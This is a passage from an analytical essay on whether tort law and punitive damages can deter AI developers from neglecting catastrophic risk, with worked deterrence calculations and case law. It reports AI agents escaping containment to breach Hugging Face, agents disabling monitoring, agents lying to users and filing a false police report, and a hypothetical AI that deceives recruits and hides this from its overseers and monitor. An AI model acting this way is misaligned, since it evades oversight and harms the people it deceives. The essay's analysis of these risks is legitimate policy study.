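Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, warns that the worst catastrophes could be so disruptive that the legal system no longer functions. This is very unlikely after a $200 billion cyberattack, which would leave most institutions standing. It is much more plausible after an engineered pandemic that killed a large share of the population, and in the case of human extinction f is zero. Anthropic itself warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing to sell shares to the public, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

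A developer's owners would presumably lose their investment in such a catastrophe even without a lawsuit. But they would lose it whether or not the company had met the due-care standard, so the financial incentive is again like that of strict liability. The $5 billion developer would go no further than the basic regime.

### How much do AI companies have to lose?

Deterrence depends on what the company's owners would lose, including the value of its future profits. Victims can collect only what a court can seize or sell, which may be much less. The Raines' 2025 complaint put OpenAI's value at $300 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If Anthropic failed, suppliers owed money under those contracts could compete with injured people for whatever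 was left.

These companies are far richer than the developer in Ramakrishnan's example. A developer with the same choices but $131 billion to lose would buy the comprehensive regime under strict liability, and would also buy it under negligence if courts required it. Today's largest developers therefore already have a strong financial reason to prevent the catastrophe in his example, provided courts would make them pay for it.

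The outcome is different if the catastrophe is rarer and larger. If all of Ramakrishnan's probabilities are divided by 100 and the harm rises from $200 billion to $20 trillion, each regime prevents as much expected harm as before, so due care still requires the comprehensive one. But under full liability, a developer would obey that standard only if it had at least $3 trillion to lose, instead of $30 billion. In the invented example, where the safeguard costs $40 million, even a company with $131 billion in assets would skip it, because those assets raise the cost of skipping it by $13.1 million, to only $33.1 million. A company with $300 billion to lose would buy it.

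Insurance could in theory let victims collect more, but a company has little reason to buy cover for losses larger than its assets. Shavell explains that if the injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for liability he would not otherwise bear. The proportion is even larger for the $5 billion developer. Under the basic regime, full cover for a $200 billion catastrophe would cost about $2 billion at a fair price, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $50 million.

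In Shavell's model, nobody buys insurance under a negligence rule that courts apply without error, because taking due care is a cheaper way to avoid liability. Real companies might buy some because they cannot predict the standard of care courts will apply. Insurance could make them more careful if the insurer can check their precautions and adjust the premium, or less careful if it cannot. Shavell (2005) found in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that whether compulsory insurance reduces risk depends on the same condition.

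Developers may be unable to buy full insurance cover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Some AI companies have very little to lose. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI and was the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). When it filed, it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million (AiSeek, *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process*, 2026, citing court documents).

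Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) notes that the company had settled several suits over self-harm and suicide earlier in the year. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Koebler found that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media reported from the chief executive's declaration. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

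According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one bidder at an auction in early December offered just over $32 million for Character.ai's platform, and Disney offered $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. A court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Together, the bids come to about 5 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. A developer's assets can therefore shrink to a fraction of their earlier value before any catastrophe happens, and the threat of ruin then deters it less. If a company with $52 million to lose skipped a safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, its expected loss from ruin would rise by $5,200 a year.

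A company no longer needs great wealth to offer a capable model. According to Bot Mutiny, the companion chatbot company Character.AI had cut its costs by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. Another small company could do the same with a model that is more dangerous when misused, and the company would have few assets to lose if that happened.

The injured may have no claim against the new owner either. The company is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, the buyer generally takes the business without its old liabilities, and people with claims against the company share the proceeds with its other creditors.

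A company this poor may be unable to pay damages even for ordinary harm, and the lower limit of the deterrence gap falls below Δo. At the rate Character.AI was losing money in August, $52 million would last about six months. *Raine* is still undecided more than fifteen months after the parents sued, so a similar claim against a company in that position could easily reach judgment after the money ran out.

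## Do AI companies behave as the calculation predicts?

The developer in these calculations considers only the price of a precaution and what it would pay in damages or lose in bankruptcy. Real companies also want to keep their customers and stay out of trouble with state governments, and some of the people who run them would hate to cause a disaster. If those motives are strong enough, a company will take precautions that the calculations predict it will skip.

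The other pressures on a company might not need to be very strong. The $40 million safeguard costs $20 million a year more than the ordinary claims it avoids, and for a company with $131 billion to lose, the threat of ruin cuts that shortfall to $6.9 million. But the kind of risk that triggers each pressure matters as much as its strength, because a pressure that grows only with ordinary injuries will give a company little reason to adopt a safeguard that mainly prevents catastrophes.

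### Lost reputation

Economists often measure damage to a company's reputation through its share price. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, did this for companies that had misstated their finances. They divided each company's fall in value into parts. About a quarter of the loss corrected the earlier overpricing caused by the misstatements, and 8.8 percent reflected the fines and settlements that investors expected. They attributed the remaining 66.6 percent to lost reputation, meaning the profits a company would forgo because investors, customers and suppliers would deal with it on worse terms. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Because it is calculated by subtracting the other parts from the total, it includes any error in estimating them.

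In the safeguard example, a company would buy the $40 million safeguard if it lost slightly more than $1 of reputation for every dollar of damages. A reputational loss of $2.50 per dollar of damages would close the deterrence gap, and at $7.50, skipping the safeguard would cost the company $170 million a year.

That ratio probably does not carry over to catastrophic AI risk, because it comes from companies that deceived the people they did business with. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo note that earlier studies, including Karpoff and Lott's, found small and insignificant losses where the victims were the public at large. A VoxEU column refers to a need for more effective sanctions for wrongs to third parties. The difference makes sense because a customer who learns that a company cheats its customers can protect himself by leaving,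 but one who learns that a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic faces the same danger whichever chatbot he uses.

Injured users are customers, so damage to a company's reputation may add a good deal to the cost of ordinary harm. The effect is not obvious even for that kind of harm. When states sued OpenAI in October 2026, more than a year after the Raines did, they put ChatGPT's share of the American market at nearly half.

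If reputational losses were a fixed multiple of damages, they too would depend on ordinary claims. Suppose a safeguard against weapons misuse costs $40 million and prevents $50 million of expected catastrophic harm but only $2 million of expected ordinary harm. Even if reputational losses were 7.5 times damages, a developer that skipped the safeguard would expect to lose only $17 million, with $2 million in damages and $15 million in lost reputation.

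Selling shares to the public could change this a little. Anthropic warns investors about catastrophic risks in its filing, and a listed company that misled them about such risks would commit the kind of misconduct that Karpoff, Lee and Martin found so expensive. This gives a company a reason to be candid with investors, but it can disclose a danger without spending anything to reduce it.

### What comes out in court

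In the 1990s, when several countries were reconsidering their malpractice laws, doctors' organisations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, which would have made it easier for patients to win. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, Jacob and Shapira (2022) attribute this to doctors' concern for their reputations. Doctors rarely pay malpractice damages themselves, but insurance cannot restore their reputations. In a negligence case, lawyers argue about whether the doctor could have avoided the harm and how the doctor compares with other doctors. Under strict liability, outsiders learn little more than that the treatment caused an injury.

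However, Jacob and Shapira say that bad news hurts a company only if someone reveals it, it spreads widely enough, people trust the source, and they see it as a sign of how the company will behave in future. Litigation can help meet all four conditions.

The suits against OpenAI show how this might work for AI. Ramakrishnan lists six other complaints over suicides or killings, with allegations similar to the Raines' about rushed safety testing of GPT-4o. Some of the plaintiffs say that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. One alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. OpenAI maintains that its testing was thorough.

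The shortened testing allegedly covered catastrophic risks, so suits over ordinary deaths can embarrass a company for neglecting the broad precautions that damages do least to encourage. Ramakrishnan notes that plaintiffs have a reason to look for such evidence, because juries tend to award more when the defendant's conduct was egregious. But a lawyer suing over a suicide has little use for the results of a bioweapons evaluation and might not be able to obtain them. A settlement can also end the search before anyone testifies. Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the value of information to outsiders before sealing documents or enforcing secret settlements.

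*Informational Properties of Liability Regimes* cautions that an inquiry into fault gives outsiders better information only if the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough, and otherwise adds noise. That could well happen in AI cases, since experts still disagree about what adequate testing looks like.

Evidence from other industries suggests that lawsuits affect companies through more than the damages. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick as writing that several empirical studies found that reputational harm from litigation deters more effectively than the money. He also cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start car recalls. Jacob and Shapira think reputation helps explain why laws that cap malpractice damages rarely work, since a cap limits what a doctor might owe but does not make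 being sued less unpleasant.

This evidence deserves only limited weight. Karpoff and Lott's study, one of those Fitzpatrick cites, found little reputational loss when the victims were the general public. None of this research measures the deterrence gap for AI. Measuring it would require knowing which safeguards developers considered and rejected, what each would have cost, and how much harm of each kind it would have prevented. Developers know the first two, but nobody knows the third for catastrophes.

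### State attorneys general

State governments can sue without an injured client and can ask for more than compensation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix note that these states filed separately but coordinated their suits, shared counsel and reused long passages. Much of what they allege is ordinary harm under consumer protection law, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. But the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of creating AI agents that hacked into other companies and lied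 to users. Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, a remedy very different from compensating an injured user.

California went further in November, when it sued OpenAI over an attack that did little measurable damage. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but no customer-facing models or applications. Ordinary damages for the breach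 would probably be small.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. One of the state's theories is public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) explains this theory as an argument that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. The attorney general wants a judge to order the company to change those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

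No court has yet ruled on this theory. If courts accept it, a developer could face legal consequences for a danger that has so far caused only minor harm, which would come much closer to closing the deterrence gap than any negligence award could.

The penalties may be modest. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Penalties would make up the $20 million shortfall in the safeguard example only if a developer expected 8,000 such violations a year, or 2,000 at Florida's maximum penalty. A court could easily reach those numbers if it counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

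California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter more. Suppose a developer saved the $40 million by skipping the safeguard, and a court treated those savings as profit from breaking the law. The developer would then lose money by skipping it if the chance of having to surrender the savings was above 50 percent, even though nobody had put a value on the catastrophe.

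Settlements can be larger still. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settle claims by nearly every state. But those claims were about ordinary harm on an enormous scale. Attorneys general are also more likely to act on something the public has noticed. If a company quietly skips a safeguard against biological weapons and no incident follows, they have little to sue over.

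Private groups have tried a similar approach. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models acted without human control. In one, a model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction, so their suit would not increase the damages a developer expects to pay.

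### Managers, employees and Anthropic's delay

Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to assume either that AI companies are driven entirely by narrow self-interest or that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

AI companies take many of their precautions after an incident. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with stronger protections around suicide, after a year of lawsuits over suicides. (The watchdog group Common Sense Media later found that some of the protections did not work as intended.) After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits or bad publicity caused either change, but in both cases the company was responding to a danger that was already apparent.

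Anthropic's decision to delay training a model is harder to explain that way. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

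No damages award compelled any of this, and a developer that considered only ordinary claims would presumably have started on time. The decision is good evidence that at least one company sometimes spends money on catastrophic risk for other reasons, but weaker evidence of what those reasons are. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the four organisations had sued it earlier that month. It also has enough assets for the threat of ruin to have some influence on it. Amodei may simply have thought the delay was right, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered.

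The delay may not improve safety much either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. No law requires Anthropic to delay next time.

Managers can also have more at stake than shareholders. Ramakrishnan points out that when a company fails, its officers and directors may lose social status and political influence as well as money. The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in the state. The threat of personal liability could make a chief executive more careful than the company's own liability would, although Florida has not yet won this claim.

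Employees may care about catastrophic risk whether or not anyone could sue over it. A bad reputation can also cost the company money because, as Jacob and Shapira note, workers may demand higher wages after hearing bad news about an employer. But employees often lack the final say. If the allegations about GPT-4o are right, safety staff asked for more time and did not get it.

### Competition

A precaution that delays a release can lose sales to a rival. The developer bears that loss in full, but society may lose very little if customers buy a similar model from someone else. Let K be the profit that the developer loses to rivals by taking the precaution, and let B be only what the precaution costs society. The developer now skips the precaution when B + K is more than Δo, so the deterrence gap becomes

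Δo − K < B < Δo + Δc

If K is $10 million, the developer will skip even the $15 million safeguard, which it would otherwise have bought because of ordinary claims alone. If K is above $20 million, it will skip the safeguard even if the testing is free.

The alleged rush to launch GPT-4o before a Google event would be an example of competitive pressure. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices might spread to its competitors by weakening their incentives to be careful.

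Companies that accept a restriction tend to want their rivals to accept it too. After its settlement, Meta quickly urged competitors to adopt similar child-safety measures. OpenAI told the states it wants to work with them on industry-wide policies, and Amodei calls in his essay for laws that would bind every frontier developer. These appeals are partly self-serving, but their economic reasoning is sound because K shrinks when every company has to wait.

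Competition can become more dangerous when a company is already in trouble. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused a harm too large to pay for but has not yet lost in court. It might "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. The more certain it is to lose its assets over the first harm, the less it has to lose by causing a second. In a race to build far more capable AI, such a company could cut safety work even though the first harm showed that it needed more.

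### Reasons not to look for a danger

Suppose a developer has not tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer would skip the $40 million safeguard whatever the tests showed, the results are of no use to it, and a jury might later see a bad result. A purely self-interested company would not pay for those tests. It has more reason to test for everyday faults, since fixing them reduces the claims it pays. The incentive to remain ignorant is likely to be strongest for catastrophic risks.

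Ramakrishnan considers the disincentive to research risks one of the main drawbacks of relying on tort law. Companies already have reason to avoid learning about their products' risks, because the findings could harm their reputations, and the threat of lawsuits gives them another. A company can point to its research as proof of care, but the same records may help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger, which could expose it to punitive damages. Makers of cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test or report. Ramakrishnan finds no comparable regime for AI, although California and New York now require frontier developers to disclose safety protocols. He calls the problem "quite disturbing" because society depends on developers to discover risks that nobody yet understands well.

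The California suit shows how plaintiffs can use a company's own findings against it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Boone reports that the attorney general cited both in the complaint. A cautious lawyer might now advise other companies to publish less, or not to do such research.

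OpenAI published these findings, so the incentive to stay silent is not overwhelming. But the state had already announced its investigation in September, which made silence risky too. According to Xinhua, the attorney general also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. A company that hides known risks can therefore face a claim of deception.

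If a company never tests its AI, it has no findings to hide. A court could still rule that failing to test breached the duty of care, as the Raines want, but causation is hardest to prove when nobody knows what the tests would have found.

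## Can damages in ordinary cases be raised to cover the catastrophic risk?

Punitive damages in ordinary cases could make the $40 million safeguard worth buying without anyone having to collect $500 billion. A developer that skips the safeguard pays $20 million a year in ordinary claims, so courts would only need to more than double that amount. If they add $1 of punitive damages to every dollar of compensation, skipping the safeguard costs $40 million, the same as buying it. At any higher ratio, buying it is cheaper. At 2.5 to 1, the developer pays an extra $50 million, which equals all the expected catastrophic harm that the safeguard would have prevented.

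Diamond (1997), in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages for Reckless Disregard*, argues that punitive damages reduce efficiency when a rational defendant already bears all the costs it imposes on society, but may increase it when compensation leaves out some of those costs.

### What existing law allows

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a jury may award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, which includes "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk such an award if it released a dangerous model and then argued in court that it had been unable to reduce the risk. In California, where the Raines sued, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, but malice can include a conscious disregard of other people's safety.

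The best-known precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. A car hit a stalled Ford Pinto from behind on a freeway, and the Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning Richard Grimshaw, a thirteen-year-old passenger. Jurors heard evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was dangerous and could have made it safer for a few dollars a car. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that figure, citing evidence that Ford had weighed lives against profits.

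The reduced award was 1.4 times the compensation. At that ratio, skipping the $40 million safeguard would cost the developer $48 million, so it would buy the safeguard.

Juries seem to dislike the kind of calculation that leads a company to skip a safeguard. In an experiment published in 2000, Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save. They tended to punish the company more for having made the comparison, and a company that put a higher value on life could face a larger award. This reaction makes it more expensive to skip a safeguard knowingly, but it also gives companies a reason not to write the comparison down, or not to make it.

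The developer in the example might escape punitive damages, however, because skipping its safeguard is not clearly reckless. The *Restatement (Third)* calls an omission reckless if the actor knows of the risk, or of facts that make it obvious, and the burden of the precaution is "so slight relative to the magnitude of the risk" that leaving it out shows indifference. A $40 million burden is not slight relative to $70 million of expected harm. Skipping the safeguard would look much more reckless if the safeguard prevented $5 billion of expected harm. Existing law is therefore most useful when a safeguard costs little relative to the harm it prevents and the developer knows this.

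Courts would also need to award punitive damages fairly often. If they award them in only a fifth of claims, measured by value, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in those cases has to be above 5 to 1 before the developer buys the safeguard.

Some juries award much more. In *Trebelhorn v. Prime Wimbledon SPE*, an Oregon case, a tenant's leg went through a rotten walkway. The companies that owned and managed the building knew the walkway needed safety repairs and had chosen not to make them. The jury awarded just under $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages against each company. But judges often reduce such awards. According to FindLaw, the Oregon Supreme Court approved cutting the punitive damages in *Goddard v. Farmers Insurance Company* from $20 million to about $2.5 million, four times the compensation.

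### Weil's near-miss damages

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the catastrophes they risked when an AI system causes an ordinary injury in a way that suggests it could easily have done far worse. Courts or legislatures would impose these damages even when nobody can prove malice or recklessness. Weil's aim is to "pull forward" liability from catastrophes, where nobody could collect it, into cases where victims can.

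In his main example, a company has an AI system recruit people for a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm is therefore $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

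Those awards charge the company for the whole risk only if a case like this is sure to arise. Suppose only one in ten such deployments leads to a lawsuit, while all ten carry the same risk of catastrophe. A company deciding whether to deploy the system then expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages, a tenth of the expected harm. To charge the company for the full $2 billion, the jury would have to award each participant ten times as much, or $200 million.

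A formula that Weil sets out in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* makes this adjustment if juries apply it literally. Leaving out one factor for now, it is

S = N × CP / CT

S is the plaintiff's punitive award, N is the expected harm too large for victims to collect damages for, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total *expected* harm for which victims could collect damages. If the trial has a one-in-ten chance of injuring people, CT is $1 million (a tenth of $10 million), and the formula gives each participant $200 million in punitive damages.

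But Weil also suggests that a jury could estimate CT from the harm the system has done, since the company would probably withdraw it after the failure. That would make CT $10 million and the award $20 million, which is too low whenever lawsuits are not certain. The jury needs to know how likely the injuries were before they happened.

The correct awards can be too large to collect. In the one-in-ten case, they come to $20 billion. Gabriel Weil said in a 2024 AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that he understood insurance policies to top out at around $10 billion. For the worst risks, the figures are higher still. If a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, and each of 8 billion lives is valued at roughly $10 million, as American regulators value them, the expected harm is $80 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit, the award would have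 to be $800 billion.

The threat of ruin would still deter companies far more than it does now. A company with $131 billion to lose and only a one-in-a-million chance of being ruined by a catastrophe has an expected loss of $131,000. Adding a one-in-ten chance of losing everything over a near miss raises the expected loss to about $13 billion. That is less than $80 billion, but it would justify a great deal of spending on safety.

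### A multiplier for those who escape

Economists argued for raising damages without proof of recklessness well before Weil did. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that deterrence usually calls for punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. The award should then make up for the cases in which the injurer pays nothing. If the harm is $100,000 and injurers pay one time in four, total damages should be $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive.

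This multiplier corrects the lower limit of the deterrence gap. If the developer pays for only half of the preventable ordinary harm, doubling the damages restores its expected claims to $20 million. The developer would then buy a $15 million safeguard but not the $40 million one, because the multiplied awards still cover only ordinary harm.

Multiplying the damages for the catastrophe itself would achieve nothing, because the developer could not pay even the original amount. Weil keeps the principle that damages should make up for liability the injurer would otherwise escape, but he applies it to harm that has not happened and adds the charge to a lawsuit over someone else's ordinary injury. For the safeguard, his $50 million plus the restored $20 million equals the full $70 million.

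Courts have not adopted the multiplier as a general rule. Asked about this on AXRP, Weil said that judges should not be expected to follow his advice when they have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who are much more prestigious. He suspects that many judges and scholars see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, a view that fits requiring malice or recklessness better than it fits awarding such damages for ordinary carelessness.

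Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish companies effectively, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the employees responsible. This matters less for deterrence, at least if managers care about shareholders' losses.

### Precautions that reduce both kinds of harm

Weil would reserve punitive damages for injuries related to the catastrophic risk. His test is whether a developer that worked hard to prevent the injury would also tend to reduce the chance of catastrophe. He measures this with an elasticity. If the precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. The full formula is

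S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all the injuries that victims could sue over.

Suppose a developer expects $15 million of harm from bad medical advice, with an elasticity of 0.2, and $5 million of harm from agents that deceive people, with an elasticity of 1. The average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.4. If N is $50 million, a patient with a $1 million loss receives $1.25 million in punitive damages, and a victim of deception with the same loss receives $6.25 million. Expected punitive damages still total $50 million, but more of that is awarded for deception, the kind of failure that could lead to something worse.

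Weil takes seriously the worry that, under the proposal, developers might prevent small injuries without reducing the large risk. How well his formula prevents this depends on whether juries actually estimate N. Suppose the developer could fix most everyday faults with a patch that does nothing about the risk of catastrophe. The next table compares the developer's total yearly costs, in millions of dollars, under a simple 2.5-to-1 rule and under the formula. It counts only the $20 million of ordinary harm that the safeguard would prevent and treats all of that harm as equally related to the catastrophic risk.

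| What the developer does | Cost under a fixed 2.5-to-1 ratio | Cost under Weil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 70 |
| Spends 5 on a patch that prevents 18 of the ordinary harm | 12 | 57 |
| Spends 10 on a patch that prevents all 20 of it | 10 | 10 |
| Buys the safeguard for 40 | 40 | 40 |

With a fixed ratio, the first patch saves the developer most of the punitive damages as well as most of the compensation. Under the formula, it saves only compensation, because the same $50 million in punitive damages is spread over $2 million of claims instead of $20 million. The developer therefore buys the safeguard, unless it can eliminate every claim with the second patch. In that case, as Weil acknowledges, the formula fails because nobody has a claim to bring.

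Elasticity matters most if juries cannot estimate N and instead use something like a fixed ratio. A developer can then reduce the damages it owes only by preventing ordinary injuries, which makes a catastrophe less likely only if the same precautions reduce both risks. Courts that use a fixed ratio therefore have good reason to apply it only to injuries with a high elasticity.

### What the Constitution allows

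The Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it struck down a punitive award of $145 million in a case where compensatory damages were $1 million. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and that when the compensation is substantial, an equal amount in punitive damages may be the most a court can allow. Calandrillo (2012) calls the Court's approach misguided, but lower courts have to follow it.

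The limit affects some safeguards much more than others. The table shows what the developer pays each year for skipping the $40 million safeguard and for skipping the weapons safeguard, which costs the same and prevents as much catastrophic harm but only $2 million of ordinary harm.

| Punitive damages per dollar of compensation | Testing and monitoring safeguard | Weapons safeguard |
|---|---|---|
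| None | $20 million | $2 million |
| $1 | $40 million | $4 million |
| $2.50 | $70 million | $7 million |
| $9 | $200 million | $20 million |
| $25 | $520 million | $52 million |

A single-digit ratio is more than enough to make the first safeguard worth adding, although a 1-to-1 limit would leave the developer indifferent between adding it and skipping it. For the weapons safeguard, a 9-to-1 ratio raises the developer's expected damages to only half of the $40 million cost. At that ratio, the developer saves money by skipping any safeguard that costs more than ten times the ordinary harm it prevents. The constitutional limit therefore weakens deterrence most for safeguards that mainly prevent catastrophe.

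Weil's drug trial requires a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the 100 participants would receive $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion. The limit would also weaken his formula's protection against the $5 million patch. With $2 million of claims left after the patch, the developer would pay at most $18 million in punitive damages. Its total cost would then be at most $25 million, including the patch, and the developer would no longer buy the safeguard.

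The Constitution limits what punitive damages may punish as well as their size. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages and $821,000 in compensation. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, though it may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. A developer's disregard of catastrophic risk could therefore justify an award near the top of the permitted range, but a jury could not follow Weil's proposal and add up the expected harm to everyone else.

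Some precedent helps plaintiffs, because the Court has long allowed juries to consider harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the lead opinion gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. It said a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages. This is close to Weil's idea of a near miss. But in *Philip Morris*, the Court explained that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff.

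Each plaintiff bears only a tiny share of the expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe consists of 100,000 deaths among 340 million Americans. A trial participant's chance of dying in it is the 0.2 percent chance that it happens multiplied by the roughly 0.03 percent chance of being among the dead, or about 6 in 10 million. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected harm to that participant is about $6, compared with the $20 million that Weil would award.

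Weil thinks legislation would help because a statute could give developers fair notice, which is one of the Court's concerns. That seems right, but notice does not answer the objection in *Philip Morris* that punitive damages may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to make the charge a civil penalty paid into a public fund, since one plaintiff would then not appear to be collecting for harm to strangers. Weil already proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Sending the money to a fund would also reduce the oddity of paying someone $20 million for a $100,000 injury.

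### Asking a jury for a tiny probability

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of Weil's proposal. The proposal would be a new use of punitive damages that might violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Injuries that are correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would probably improvise their estimates of the correlation, which would vary a lot and fail to use all the available information. The signal to developers would also be so unclear that they might consider a strong legal team a safer investment than safety research.

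The first criticism is persuasive against judges making the change alone. Weil agrees that they are unlikely to, and told AXRP that it would be odd for them to change the rule on punitive damages only for AI. But a legislature can limit a statute to AI. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but thinks they might if they were already considering something more drastic, such as a ban on training the most powerful models.

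The estimates are a harder problem. A jury that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent will cut the award by 90 percent, and experts' estimates differ by more than that. Weil suggests estimating the probability from tests of the model. One set of tests would estimate the probability that a system is capable of causing a particular kind of catastrophe, and another the probability that it would do so if it could. A 20 percent chance of the first and a 1 percent chance of the second would give the 0.2 percent in his example. Adding up all the studied routes to catastrophe gives a minimum for N, because others may exist.

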